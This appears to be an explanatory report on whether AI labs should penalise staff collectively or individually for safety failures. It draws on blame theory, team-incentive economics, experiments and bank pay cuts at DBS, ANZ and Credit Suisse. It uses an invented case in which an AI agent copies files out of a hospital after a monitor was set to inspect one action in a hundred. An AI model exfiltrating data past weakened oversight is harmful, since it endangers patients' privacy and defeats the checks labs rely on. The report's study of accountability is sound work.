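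Whether someone failed in their duty is a separate question from how much they contributed to the failure. Suppose a recruiter at the lab happened to see the training team's log and could have stopped the release by calling the chief executive. The recruiter's silence is as much a but-for cause of the leak as the missing retest, but finding faults was not the recruiter's job. A senior person may have contributed little and still have failed badly in their role. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) describes an oil executive who did less to cause a spill than the workers on the rig, but whose neglect of duty may still make the executive one of the spill's most important causes.

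A person's causal contribution, blame and role responsibility can therefore differ. The engineer who turned down the monitor in the invented lab made a large causal contribution, but deserves little blame if a manager had assured them that the agent had passed its tests. The head of deployment was responsible for checking that assurance, and also deserves blame if a competent person would have noticed the missing version number. A lab has to state which of these its pay scheme penalises; strict named-individual accountability, for example, penalises only role responsibility.

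Even as a measure of contribution, the Shapley value can give someone more blame for acting in a way that improves the group's result, as Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) show in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. Scoring each person by how much they alone could have improved the result avoids this, but the scores can add up to more than the total loss. Their own method avoids both problems by leaving some of the blame unassigned. In their simulations, the methods that assigned more total blame also tended to be less reliable when the evidence about each participant was incomplete. The participants were software agents, not employees, but records of a real safety failure are usually incomplete, so a board that can't tell who did what would be wise to leave part of a penalty unassigned.

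### When nobody's act was decisive

If stopping the release took two objections and all three reviewers approved it, none of them could have stopped it alone, so one could conclude that none of them is responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call this kind of result a responsibility gap and illustrate it with two factories that each have 20 kg of a pollutant to dispose of. If a factory is responsible only when it could have prevented the harm whatever the other did, neither factory is ever responsible, even if only one of them pollutes.

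Thompson replies that everyone involved could point to someone else and say "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If the excuse is valid for one person, it is valid for all of them, and no one counts as having caused the harm. Thompson would therefore count an act as a cause if, with no other sufficient act present, the harm would not have happened without it. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. Even if no one can say who caused the hospital leak, it may be easy to say who failed to repeat the test.

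The legal scholar Richard Wright reaches a similar result with a test that Halpern (2014) compares with the structural approach in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. Wright asks whether an act was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Any two approvals were enough for the release, and each reviewer was a necessary member of such a pair, so all three were causes. By this test, even someone who adds a teaspoon of water to a flood contributes to the damage, though Wright agrees that such a trivial contributor should not be liable. The UK Supreme Court disagreed with Wright that causation is purely a question of fact, and thought that whether a very small contribution counts as a cause depends on why someone is asking. The disagreement hardly matters for a pay scheme, since a lab could set a minimum share below which it deducts no pay on either view.

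Another reply is that a group's blame depends on how hard it would have been for its members to coordinate. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen whose lake will be empty if ten or more of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each bears almost no individual blame, yet the group clearly killed the fish. If the fishermen had no common language, they would deserve little blame as a group. Three reviewers who share an office and a message channel could have coordinated in five minutes, so the voting rule would be a weak excuse for them.

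Some philosophers accept that a group can be responsible even when its members are not. Philip Pettit has called this the "problem of no hands", and David Cooper compared collective blame to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and cannot be divided among them. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that both Pettit and Thompson concluded too quickly that individual responsibility is inadequate. The reviewers' case supports Braham and van Hees, since we can easily say what each reviewer did wrong. Cooper's comparison better fits faults that build up over years of separate, competent changes to the code.

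Thompson later took a middle position. An investigation can identify far more individual responsibility than organisations usually admit, but the shares may still add up to less than the harm. If so, the Shapley value, whose shares always add up to the whole, assigns people some responsibility that they don't bear. This is less of a problem for pay than for morality, because a board only has to divide the penalty, and it can choose a smaller penalty.

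Thompson also criticises investigators who decline to look for individual responsibility. The commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks deliberately blamed nobody, and one of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks this gave future decision makers poorer guidance. Anthropic's blameless approach to its test incidents is open to the same criticism, although its justification, honest reporting, is better than the commission's, which was political survival.

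Thompson proposes making specific people responsible in advance for the organisation's design. They would look for structural defects and either fix them or recommend changes, and they would answer for failing to do so even if many other people caused the eventual disaster. They need to be independent of the people they oversee and also know the work well, which is a difficult combination because much of that knowledge comes from friendly colleagues. An AI lab could assign one person to check every month that each test has a working monitor, someone on call and someone with the power to stop it. If that person knew the on-call rota was empty and did nothing, the lab could penalise a clear personal failure, whatever share of the leak a formula gave to everyone else.

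## When everyone loses pay, does each person take more care?

A lab that uses a collective penalty doesn't have to work out each person's share of a failure. Whether the penalty makes people more careful is much less certain, because each person can rely on the others to be careful instead.

### Fifty people and a $1 million penalty

Suppose that proper care costs each of the fifty people in the invented lab $2,000 a year in unpaid evenings and slower projects, and that each careful person cuts the chance of a serious failure by half a percentage point. If a failure happens, the lab takes $1 million from the group's pay, or $20,000 from each person. Being careful then saves each person $100 on average (0.5% of $20,000), so someone who cared only about money would not give up $2,000 to do it.

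Taking care would still be worthwhile. If a failure costs the lab $1 million, each careful person saves it $5,000 on average. The staff would also gain if all of them took care. The chance of failure would fall by 25 percentage points, say from 30% to 5%, so each person would avoid $5,000 in expected penalties for $2,000 of effort. But each of the fifty could save that $2,000 of effort by quietly stopping, which would add only $100 to their own expected penalties.

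A bigger penalty or a smaller group changes the answer.

| Penalty | Loss per person | What one person's care saves them | Worth $2,000 of care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million split among 50 | $20,000 | $100 | No |
| $1 million split among 3 | $333,333 | $1,667 | No |
| $1 million split between 2 | $500,000 | $2,500 | Yes |
| $20 million split among 50 | $400,000 | $2,000 | Breaks even |
| $1 million from each of 50 | $1 million | $5,000 | Yes |

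Splitting $1 million works only for a team of two. Real small teams may do better, because each member probably has more than half a point of influence. In *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) also found that small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees only the joint result. Their model fitted American survey data on employment.

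The economist Bengt Holmström proved the general result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). As Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the problem, several people choose how much effort to make, and nobody can see anyone else's. Together they produce a result worth x dollars. Each person's pay can depend only on x. The argument then takes four steps:

1. The group does best if each person keeps adding effort until the last hour adds as much to x as it costs that person.
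2. Each person actually compares the cost of the last hour with the rise in their own pay. If their pay rises by s dollars for every extra dollar of x, they stop when s times the extra output equals the cost.
3. The two stopping points coincide only if s is 1, so every member has to gain or lose a full dollar whenever the result changes by a dollar.
4. If the members divide exactly x among themselves, an extra dollar of x gives them one extra dollar to divide. Their values of s therefore add up to 1, and with two or more members they cannot all equal 1.

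When fifty people share a loss equally, s is 1/50, which is why $5,000 of benefit to the lab was worth only $100 to the person who provided it.

Holmström's solution was to bring in an outsider who keeps whatever the group's members forfeit. A lab can do this because it keeps the bonuses it does not pay, so the theorem does not prevent it from taking $1 million from each of the fifty. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017), which uses professional cycling as its example, warns that such simple solutions work when hidden effort is the only problem. Riders also know privately how fit they are on the day. The sprinter Mark Cavendish criticised managers for having the team support a contender for the overall win who was unwell that day, instead of supporting Cavendish's sprints, although Cavendish was strong. An evaluator may likewise know that a test is out of date, and a threat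 to everyone's pay does not by itself get that knowledge to the person signing the release.

Penalties of $1 million each would also be hard to impose. The staff would lose $50 million in total for a failure that cost the lab $1 million, so the lab would gain $49 million and have an incentive to declare a failure. It could remove that incentive by paying the money to an outside fund. Even if everyone took care, each person would face a 5% chance of losing $1 million, and would want at least $50,000 a year in extra pay to accept that risk. The staff might not believe the threat either, because a lab that took $1 million from each of fifty people it needed could expect its competitors to hire many of them.

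Ability to pay is less of an obstacle where staff hold large share awards. At the offer price, $1 million is about a sixteenth of the average Anthropic employee's unvested shares. A 10% fall in the share price would cost that employee $1.6 million on paper, so taking care that cut the chance of such a fall by half a percentage point would be worth $8,000 to them, well above the cost of the care. But half a point is a lot of influence for one of roughly 5,300 people. If the employee's care cut the chance by a hundredth of a point, it would be worth $160 to them.

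### Peer pressure

These sums leave out guilt and peer pressure. In Kandel and Lazear's *Peer Pressure and Partnerships* (1992), workers also respond to guilt, and to shame if others find out that they have slacked. Each worker adds effort until the cost of more effort equals their share of the extra output plus the relief from that pressure. In the invented lab the share is worth $100, so the relief would have to be worth $1,900, which it easily could be for an engineer who would hate to have caused a hospital leak.

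A collective penalty gives colleagues a reason to press each other to take care. When an evaluator skips a retest, the other 49 people lose $100 each in expected pay, or $4,900 between them, which is more than the retest costs. But each of them has only $100 to gain from starting an awkward conversation, so people can also free-ride by leaving the monitoring to others. Still, asking "did you rerun this?" takes a minute, and a team leader can save $1,000 in expected pay by persuading ten people to take care.

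In *Collective Sanctions* (2003), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson's main argument for group punishment is that group members, even if they deserve no blame, are often better placed than outsiders to identify and control whoever might do harm, and a threat to all of them gives them a reason to do it. An engineer on the infrastructure team could see in seconds that the monitor was inspecting one action in a hundred, while an outside investigator might need weeks to find the setting.

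Supporters also expect group members to reveal the culprit afterwards. But *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023) describes the research behind both claims as scant and largely informal, with mostly historical examples and little attention to the burden on innocent members. The employer bears part of that burden, because workers need compensation for the effort of watching one another and the unpleasantness of being watched, as Barron and Gjerde (1997) point out in *Peer pressure in an agency relationship*.

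Colleagues cannot monitor each other's work if they cannot see it or judge its quality. The policy team in the invented lab could read the evaluators' result but had no way to judge whether one round of tests was enough. The evaluators may not have known that the monitor's setting had changed. Kandel and Lazear use their theory to explain why partnerships are so common among people in similar occupations. A lawyer, for example, can usually tell when another lawyer's work is careless.

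This favours penalising one specialised team over penalising all fifty people. But the version number was lost between two teams, and penalising only one of them would give the other no reason to check the handover. Penalising both teams at a handover might work better, provided each has somebody who can understand the other's work.

Peer pressure can also encourage silence. If an evaluator is the first to discover the out-of-date test, and reporting it counts as a failure under the scheme, the report would cost 49 colleagues $20,000 each, or $980,000 in total. To avoid giving staff a financial reason to keep each other quiet, a lab would need to exempt problems that they report before any harm occurs.

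### Bystanders and mice

Darley and Latané ran the best-known experiment on diffusion of responsibility, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They put New York students alone in separate rooms for a discussion over an intercom. One of the other participants, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought only they could hear it, 85% went for help before the victim's microphone cut out, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were. The experiment involved no money, and the groups were small, with 13, 26 and 13 students.

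Many of those who stayed put had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they did not seem indifferent. Students in the larger groups said the presence of others had not affected what they did. This is a reason to distrust staff surveys that ask people whether they feel responsible for safety.

Having more listeners barely reduced the victim's chance of getting help. If each of five people has a 31% chance of going for help and they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes is about 84%, almost the same as for a single listener. But the larger group was slower. Darley and Latané estimated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a lone listener would have acted in about half of cases and a group of five in none. That sort of delay would matter to a lab dealing with an agent that is copying files out of a hospital.

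Darley and Latané began their paper with the newspaper story of 38 neighbours who supposedly watched the murder of Kitty Genovese and did nothing. Later researchers discredited the story, but the laboratory finding that people are less likely to help when others are present has held up better. Fischer and colleagues' 2011 review, which pooled results from more than 7,700 participants, found this effect on average, though it was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Philpot and colleagues reported in 2020 that somebody intervened in about nine out of ten street conflicts recorded by security cameras in three countries. Both findings can be true, since each person in a crowd may be less likely to help even if someone usually does.

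*The Bystander Effect in Human-Robot Interaction* (Liu, Korbanka and colleagues, 2025) reports that people are less likely to help a social robot when bystanders are present. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Gratitude makes people more helpful, but it doesn't overcome the bystander effect*, gratitude did not remove the effect. Neither study tested a pay penalty. doc.surf's encyclopedia article *Bystander effect* mentions studies that found employees similarly reluctant to tell managers about their concerns.

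Darley and Latané's students could be fairly sure that going for help would work, but participants in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) could not be sure that behaving well would achieve anything. The 252 participants in Bonn, mostly students, chose between taking €10 and saving a laboratory mouse. When each person decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if even one person took the money. In those groups, 58.6% took it, and no group saved its mice.

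A second experiment replaced the mice with donations to a children's cancer charity. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% took the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. When participants unexpectedly had to choose again, the share rose to about 71% in groups but barely changed among people deciding alone. In another version, people decided one after another and could see earlier choices. Once somebody had destroyed the donation by taking the money, about 95% of those who chose later took the money too.

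People in the groups greatly overestimated their own influence. In the charity experiment, a participant's chance of deciding the outcome was about 0.2%, yet more than 40% of participants gave up €10 in the first round. Even among those who thought they had no influence, about 18% gave up the money. People therefore take more care than the $100 calculation predicts, partly on principle and partly because they overestimate their influence, a mistake that experience corrects.

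Falk and colleagues did not test a collective penalty, but suppose they had fined all eight people €10 whenever the mice died. Anyone who expected someone else to take the money would have expected to pay the fine regardless, and would still have been €10 better off taking the money. The fine would have influenced only people who thought the other seven would all refuse the money.

Some safety work has this structure. If eight engineers must each close off a test machine from the internet, one open connection undoes everyone else's care, so people who expect carelessness have little reason to be careful. In the hospital leak, by contrast, any one of four teams could have stopped the failure. Suppose a careless team misses the fault half the time and a careful team misses it 10% of the time. If the other three teams are careless, one team's care cuts the chance of a leak from 6.25% to 1.25%.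 If the other three are careful, it cuts the chance from 0.05% to 0.01%. People who trust their colleagues to be careful then have almost no reason to be careful themselves, even under a shared penalty of any ordinary size.

### Fining polluters together

Environmental regulators face a version of this problem, because they can measure the pollution in a river but often cannot tell which mill it came from. Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004), in *Collective versus Random Fining*, tested two kinds of fine on 32 managers of Costa Rican coffee mills and 74 students, who played a game in pairs. Each player chose to remove between zero and three units of pollution, at a rising cost, and both received a subsidy for the total removed. If a pair removed fewer than four units, they were fined 34 points. Under the collective fine, the two players split it. Under the random fine, one player chosen at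 random paid all of it and lost the subsidy.

The best joint choice was two units each, which earned each player 74 points. A player who cut back to one unit got 72, while the partner's earnings fell to 32. One unit each, which earned 47 points apiece, was also stable, because neither player could gain by changing alone. Being careful therefore gained a player only 2 points if the partner was careful too, and lost 15 if the partner was careless, which may be why many pairs failed to reach the best outcome.

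| Players | Share of pairs making the best choice, first game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs of managers | 13–38% (collective fine) | 50–69% (random fine) |
| 21 pairs of students | 33–38% (collective fine) | 33–57% (random fine) |
| 16 pairs of students | 31–38% (random fine) | 50–63% (collective fine) |

The managers' results seem to favour random fines, but the students who played in the reverse order did better with collective ones. Practice appears to explain most of the difference. After allowing for the order of play, Alpízar and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the two fines had the same effect. This is a problem for a lab that punishes one plausible culprit when it cannot tell who caused a failure. Such a penalty resembles a random fine, and some participants in Costa Rica complained privately that random fines were unfair.

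Everyone in the experiment faced a fine, so it can't show how much care the fines added. *Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy*, a later laboratory study that Requate also co-wrote, is less encouraging. Neither collective nor random fines led people to the efficient choice, and people removed even less pollution as they gained experience. A scheme combining taxes and subsidies did better, though people tended to take slightly too much care.

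Group rewards may also encourage people to take more care. Rodriguez, Pfaff and Velez (2020) ran an experiment with 640 residents of mining communities on Colombia's Pacific coast. Each group earned a reward only if its members' combined contributions reached an environmental target. These rewards could produce efficient compliance, and sometimes more compliance than was efficient. A lab could similarly pay a bonus for a year without a serious failure, though staff may well see losing it as a penalty.

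### Shared liability for loans

The largest test of collective liability comes from small loans in the Philippines. Under the Green Bank's usual terms, women who ran small businesses borrowed in groups of five and had to cover one another's missed repayments. For *Group versus individual liability*, Giné and Karlan (2014) had the bank remove this obligation at a randomly chosen set of about half of its 169 lending centres on the island of Leyte. Borrowers still met and repaid every week. Researchers often saw groups clap when the bank announced the change.

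Defaults did not rise over the following three years. Borrowers monitored one another less, as one would expect from Levinson's argument, but the lost monitoring apparently had not been preventing many defaults. Converted centres also kept more clients, and J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, reported that they were 13.7 percentage points less likely to close. The default result calls for some caution because the existing borrowers rarely defaulted anyway. Only about 3% of their loans had anything overdue a month after the final due date, so group liability had little room to reduce defaults.

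A second trial covered 124 villages that were new to the bank and again found no significant difference in repayment. This comparison is weaker because the bank opened centres in only 68 of the villages and its loan officers were less willing to start groups without shared liability. Giné and Karlan also cite an Indian lender where missed payments fell after it switched to group liability, but the lender changed its interest rate and payment terms at the same time.

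One result favours collective penalties. Borrowers with weak social ties to their group were more likely to fall behind on repayments once the bank removed shared liability. Perhaps women who bought from one another's shops would have been ashamed to default whatever the contract required, while women who barely knew each other needed a formal reason to care. Collective penalties may therefore be useful at a lab that hires quickly, where many colleagues barely know each other.

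Shared liability can also collapse suddenly. Giné and Karlan describe earlier research on group loans after a Muslim organisation told Muslim borrowers to stop repaying. Borrowers who would have repaid on their own stopped when they could not cover the whole group's debt, and 80% of groups repaid either everything or nothing. An annual safety bonus has a similar weakness. If a failure in February cancels it for everyone, the scheme gives nobody a reason to be careful from March to December. Several smaller penalties through the year would preserve some of the incentive.

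### From mills and villages to AI labs

Theory and experiments agree fairly well that people make less effort when their own act seems unlikely to matter. The evidence that penalising the whole group stops this free-riding is weaker. In theory, a large enough group fine should produce full compliance, but in an experiment in Costa Rica, most pairs missed the best outcome the first time they played. Holmström's model suggests that defaults should rise when a bank removes a group penalty, but in the Philippines they did not.

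Students' behavior may not predict how professionals would behave. Under the collective fine, pairs of students removed too little pollution about half the time, compared with about a third of the time for pairs of managers. Managers were also far more likely to remove more than necessary. Every manager who paid a random fine removed more pollution afterwards, compared with about half of the students who paid one. If senior engineers behave like the managers, a collective penalty might make a lab too cautious in some areas, with staff delaying harmless releases to protect their bonuses.

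However, the mill managers knew exactly how much each unit of effort would reduce pollution, and each had only one partner, so they could work out from their own earnings what the partner had done. An evaluator at an AI lab does not know whether a weekend of retesting cuts the risk by half a percentage point or not at all, and cannot tell from a failure which of 49 colleagues was careless.

The Philippine borrowers also differ from lab staff in that the bank always knew who had missed a payment. Its trial is therefore good evidence about pressure among neighbours but poor evidence about failures that nobody can trace to one person. The borrowers could also see whether a neighbour's shop was doing badly, whereas few people in an AI lab can judge a colleague's training environment that easily. The weekly meetings are probably the part of the scheme most worth copying. If teams met regularly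 to go through one another's open safety problems, the work would become visible, with or without a shared penalty.

Timing may matter as much as expertise. In Falk and colleagues' study, participants learned the result within one session, and their behaviour got worse. Serious failures at a lab are rarer, so an engineer can skip checks for years without losing pay, and may conclude the checks were unnecessary.

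No published experiment seems to have tested a collective pay penalty on AI staff, but a lab could run such an experiment without waiting for a real failure. It could plant known faults in material its evaluation teams are about to review, offer some teams a shared bonus for finding them and others individual bonuses, and count how many faults each group caught. It should also count how many of their own mistakes people reported, since a shared bonus might lead teams to catch more faults but report fewer of their own mistakes.

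## What has happened when employers cut pay across a whole group?

After five major outages in one year, the Singaporean bank DBS cut the bonuses of its whole top management. ANZ, a large Australian bank, did much the same after a series of conduct and compliance failures, and the Swiss government ordered cuts for about 1,000 managers after the rescue of Credit Suisse. As in the hospital leak, many people had contributed to each failure. None of these cases was an experiment, so they show what a group penalty involves in practice, including who objects to it, much better than they show whether it makes anyone more careful.

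### DBS: a pay cut in a record year

DBS is the largest bank in Southeast Asia by assets. In March 2023 some of its online services went down for up to nine hours. On Saturday 14 October a technical fault at a data centre run by Equinix, an outside company, cut off customers of DBS and Citibank. The outage lasted more than 12 hours and also affected DBS's cash machines, so the bank reopened branches that afternoon.

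In November 2023, Singapore's central bank barred DBS from acquiring new businesses and told it to pause non-essential IT changes, both for six months. DBS's chairman, Peter Seah, promised to hold senior managers accountable for the outages through their pay. The following February, Lim (2024), in *The CEO of Southeast Asia’s largest bank is taking a $3 million*, reported that chief executive Piyush Gupta had lost 30% of his variable pay, a cut of S$4.14 million (about US$3.1 million), and that the rest of the management committee had lost 21%. The 21% is a figure for the group as a whole, so some members may have lost more than others.

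If the S$4.14 million cut was 30%, the full amount was S$13.8 million and Gupta still received about S$9.7 million. The true penalty may have been larger than 30%, because DBS's profit had risen 26% to a record S$10.3 billion, which would normally have raised bonuses. DBS announced the profit and the cuts on the same day, and its shares rose by as much as 2.8%. Holding shares would therefore not have been enough to penalise anyone for the outages, at least that day.

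DBS published no findings against individuals, although there may well have been grounds for some. Singapore's government told parliament that a network misconfiguration had stopped the bank from recovering fully at its backup data centre in October, and particular staff were presumably responsible for setting up and testing that network. But the announced pay cuts applied only to the management committee, and junior and lower-paid employees received a one-off bonus to help with the cost of living.

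The central bank let the pause on IT changes lapse at the end of April 2024, and within days DBS customers again had trouble using its digital services. Whether outages continue or stop doesn't show whether the pay cut worked, because DBS had also set aside S$80 million to make its systems more reliable. The pause probably helped too, since software changes are a common cause of outages.

The number of outages is also too small to show whether the pay cuts helped. If DBS had outages at random, averaging five a year, it would have two or fewer in about one year in eight without any improvement. The board cut pay after an unusually bad year, so the next year would probably have been better anyway. A fair test would compare DBS with similar banks that spent the same amount and faced the same restrictions but did not cut bonuses.

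### ANZ: one cut for the group, others for individuals

ANZ's failures were more varied. In September 2025 the bank admitted it had acted unconscionably in handling a government bond deal worth A$14 billion, ignored hundreds of requests for help from customers in financial difficulty, and failed to refund fees charged to thousands of customers who had died. MPA's *Elliott drops multi-million dollar bonus lawsuit against ANZ*, from the mortgage trade press, reports that ANZ settled with the markets regulator for A$240 million. The banking regulator made ANZ hold an extra A$250 million of capital and accepted a court-enforceable promise to fix its management of such risks.

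According to ANZ's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the board gave no short-term bonus for 2025 to the current and former executives based in Australia, except two acting executives, because of their "collective accountability" for managing these risks. The head of the New Zealand business also kept a bonus of A$692,131, which a separate New Zealand board had decided.

The second layer of penalties varied by person. The board reduced the next long-term share awards of some current executives and used malus to cancel unvested shares and share rights held by four executives who had left their posts.

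| Role | Further cut, beyond the lost 2025 bonus | Total forfeited over 2024 and 2025 | Total as a share of annual fixed pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former chief executive | A$7.39 million of unvested equity | A$13.49 million | 539% |
| Former head of Australian retail banking | A$2.9 million of unvested equity | A$4.4 million | 339% |
| Head of institutional banking | Half of the 2026 long-term award | A$3.5 million | 235% |
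| Head of Australian commercial banking | A quarter of the 2026 long-term award | A$2.1 million | 183% |
| Head of human resources | None | A$1.3 million | 144% |
| Chief financial officer | None | A$1.75 million | 137% |
| New chief executive | None | A$0.975 million | 39% |

The report gives only brief reasons for the individual cuts, based on each executive's position. The head of institutional banking was accountable for shortcomings in the markets business, for example, and the former head of retail for those in retail. The report does not describe what any of them did or should have done. The head of human resources lost more than a year's fixed pay over the two years with no published criticism beyond membership of the executive team.

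These totals also need careful reading, because they count the most an executive could have earned. The former chief executive, Shayne Elliott, supposedly forfeited A$13.49 million, which was the sum of four amounts:

- A$7.39 million of cancelled shares and rights
- A$3.375 million for a 2025 long-term award, which he gave up before the bank's 2024 annual meeting
- A$1.525 million for the largest bonus he could have earned in his part of 2025
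- A$1.2 million for the gap between his actual 2024 bonus and the maximum.

So only a little over half was equity he already held. About two thirds of the cancelled units were rights that would pay out only if shareholders' returns reached certain targets. A year earlier, 75% of an older batch of such rights had lapsed because ANZ missed a target. Elliott also kept shares and rights due in 2027 or later, with a face value of about A$7.9 million, though ANZ could still cancel those. The board recovered nothing it had already paid out, although MPA calls the forfeited bonuses "clawed-back".

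A lab that wanted to copy this would need to check what happens to unvested equity when people leave. ANZ's departing executives kept theirs, so the bank could still cancel it. A lab that lets a departing executive keep some shares should make sure the exit agreement preserves its right to cancel them before they vest (malus).

### The new chief executive's bonus

Nuno Matos took over from Elliott on 12 May 2025, after the failings had occurred. He still proposed that he receive no bonus, to lead by example, and the board agreed.

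ANZ counts this as A$975,000 forfeited, the maximum bonus for his months in the job, but he would probably have received much less. The chief executive's bonus depends on a group scorecard, which was 30% of the maximum after a large deduction for risk failings. On the scorecard alone, he would have earned about A$292,500. The board also proposed a long-term award for him worth A$4.69 million.

Matos's gesture may have made it easier to ask other executives to accept the same outcome. It makes little sense as an incentive, because he could not have prevented failures at a bank he had not yet joined. A lab that automatically cut new executives' pay for earlier failures would also find it harder to hire someone to repair a bad safety record. ANZ mostly avoided that problem by leaving the choice to Matos and excusing the two acting executives.

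### How far the cuts reached at ANZ

ANZ's *CPS 511 Remuneration Disclosure* (2025), which Australia's banking regulator requires, shows that the bank cut the variable pay of its senior managers and other important risk-takers by A$28.14 million for the year. Almost all of the cut fell on the most senior people. Two people who held the chief executive's job lost A$13.26 million, and 14 other senior managers lost A$13.88 million.

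The 19 highly paid employees just below them, whose work could materially affect the bank's risks, together lost A$0.11 million, or about A$5,800 each, out of some A$30 million of variable pay. For those who had held the same role for two full years, variable pay still rose by 38% on average, partly because the figure includes older awards that vested in 2025. The next group, 21 other risk-takers, lost A$0.89 million, or about A$42,000 each.

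Ordinary employees may have lost pay too. The group scorecard also helps determine the bonus pool for all staff, so the deduction for risk failings probably made the pool smaller. A cashier who had never heard of the bond deal could have received a slightly lower bonus because of it. Such a penalty is fully collective, but so small and indirect that few people would connect it with anything they had done.

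### From a shared cut to separate ones

ANZ reached these decisions in stages. In October 2024, while reviews of the failures were still under way, the board cut executives' long-term awards almost uniformly. Most received 95% of the full amount, and the chief risk officer received 90%. Shareholders thought this too lenient, and at least 25% of votes went against the pay report, which Australians call a "strike".

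After independent reviewers finished their work in 2025, the board treated executives differently according to their areas of responsibility. A lab could follow the same order by making a shared cut soon after a failure, keeping the rest of the money deferred, and deciding on individual cuts once it understands what happened. The shared cut would have to be small, or people the investigation later cleared would have good reason to ask for their money back.

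Harsher penalties did not satisfy ANZ's shareholders. Lahiri (2025), in *ANZ hit with second "strike" as shareholders dissent over pay report*, reported that 32.36% voted against the 2025 pay report. This was the second strike in two years, which lets shareholders hold a vote on removing the board. The chairman, Paul O'Sullivan, said many of those who voted against the report had told the bank it had not gone far enough. Investors can therefore consider a pay cut too lenient even when the person who loses the money considers it too harsh.

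Elliott took the second view. He sued in the Supreme Court of New South Wales in December 2025, arguing that ANZ had broken a "clear, unambiguous" agreement about his departure. ANZ replied that regulation requires its board to consider performance and risk before releasing unvested equity each year. ANZ's award terms also give it "absolute discretion" to reduce unvested variable pay, even to zero.

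Elliott dropped the case in 2026. ANZ made no payment or commitment to him, and each side paid its own costs. MPA concludes that this appears to vindicate the board. It suggests Elliott thought the case was not worth continuing, but no judge ruled on whether a board can use such discretion contrary to the terms of a departure agreement. A lab's lawyers could find the result somewhat reassuring, but they could not cite it as a precedent.

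It's too early to say whether ANZ's executives now manage risk better. Risk and the repair programme make up a quarter of their 2026 scorecards. Staff surveys may not help much in judging the results. In 2025, 90% of employees agreed they could raise concerns about risk in their team without fear of reprisals, but ANZ says such scores had been similarly high since 2022. If scores were high while the bank was ignoring customers in hardship, they probably wouldn't reveal a drop in reporting caused by the pay cuts either.

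### Credit Suisse: 1,000 managers and no finding of fault

The Swiss government imposed the deepest pay cut, at Credit Suisse. Scandals had weakened the bank for years, and clients withdrew billions in its last months. In March 2023 the government supported the bank with emergency loans and arranged its sale to a rival, UBS.

On 23 May 2023 the finance ministry ordered the bank to reduce the variable pay it still owed its managers. The executive board was to lose all of it, managers one level down 50%, and those two levels down 25%. According to Swissinfo, the executive board had already waived its variable pay soon after the takeover, so its members may have lost less from the 100% cut than it seems.

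These tiers divide a shared failure in a simple way, by treating responsibility as halving at each level below the top and as equal for everyone on the same level. If two second-level managers were each owed 200,000 francs, each would lose 100,000 francs, even if one had approved reckless loans and the other had spent two years warning against them.

Some of the managers appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the ministry in a test case brought by 12 of them. The court's *No bonus reductions for former CS Managers* (2025) summarises the judgment. The court held that the bonuses were binding contractual claims, which the constitution protects as property, so the state needed a clear law to take them away. In the court's view, the Banking Act allowed restrictions on pay only while a bank was receiving state aid. The aid had ended by August 2023, but the cuts were permanent.

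The ministry and UBS had argued that the top three levels as a whole were responsible for the bank's strategy and its collapse. The court added that they had not shown wrongdoing by any of the 12, none of whom had belonged to the highest level. This is uncomfortable for supporters of collective penalties, but it was not why the managers won. Under the Banking Act such cuts are not a punishment for misconduct, so the court held that whether the managers were responsible was legally irrelevant.

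In *Variable remuneration at Credit Suisse* (2025), the Federal Department of Finance announced an appeal against the ruling in the managers' favor, arguing that the court had overlooked exceptional circumstances that lawmakers could not have foreseen. The Federal Supreme Court kept the bonuses frozen during the appeal, according to blue News' *Federal Court halts bonus payments to former CS managers* (2025).

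The Supreme Court published its decision on 15 October 2026. *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026) reports that the ministry and UBS won, and La Télé's *Le TF confirme la suppression des bonus chez Credit Suisse comme légale* (2026) gives the main reasons. The court found that the Banking Act was a sufficient legal basis after all. It also found that cancelling the bonuses served a major public interest, given the scale of public support, and that it was unacceptable for public money to fund bonuses from the period when the crisis arose. The bank's later repayment of the aid made no difference.

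The cuts were lawful because of a banking law and a public rescue, not because anyone proved that the 12 managers had done something wrong. A private AI lab would normally have no such law or rescue to rely on. The lower court's point about contracts is more relevant to a lab. Staff with a firm contractual right to a bonus can resist losing it even after a disaster, so the lab needs to reserve the power to reduce awards before it makes them.

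The Credit Suisse case provides no evidence about how managers behaved after the cuts, because the bank no longer exists as a separate company. The prospect of cuts is also unlikely to have influenced them beforehand, since few can have expected a ministry to cancel their bonuses. The ministry's order may have made managers at other Swiss banks more careful, but nobody seems to have measured that. It took almost three and a half years to establish that the order was lawful.

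### Microsoft's security targets

Microsoft instead told executives in advance what their bonuses would depend on. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the emails of senior American officials through Microsoft's systems, and a US government review board blamed a series of avoidable errors at the company. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress on security. The next month its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that from July security would determine one third of the individual-performance part of each leader's bonus.

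This applies to the whole leadership team, like the cuts at DBS and ANZ, but the company assesses each leader separately. The company also rewards progress on planned work instead of waiting for a breach. This is an advantage where serious failures are rare, because an executive can miss a security milestone every quarter but may see a major breach only once in a career. However, executives may choose easy milestones or concentrate on whatever the company counts.

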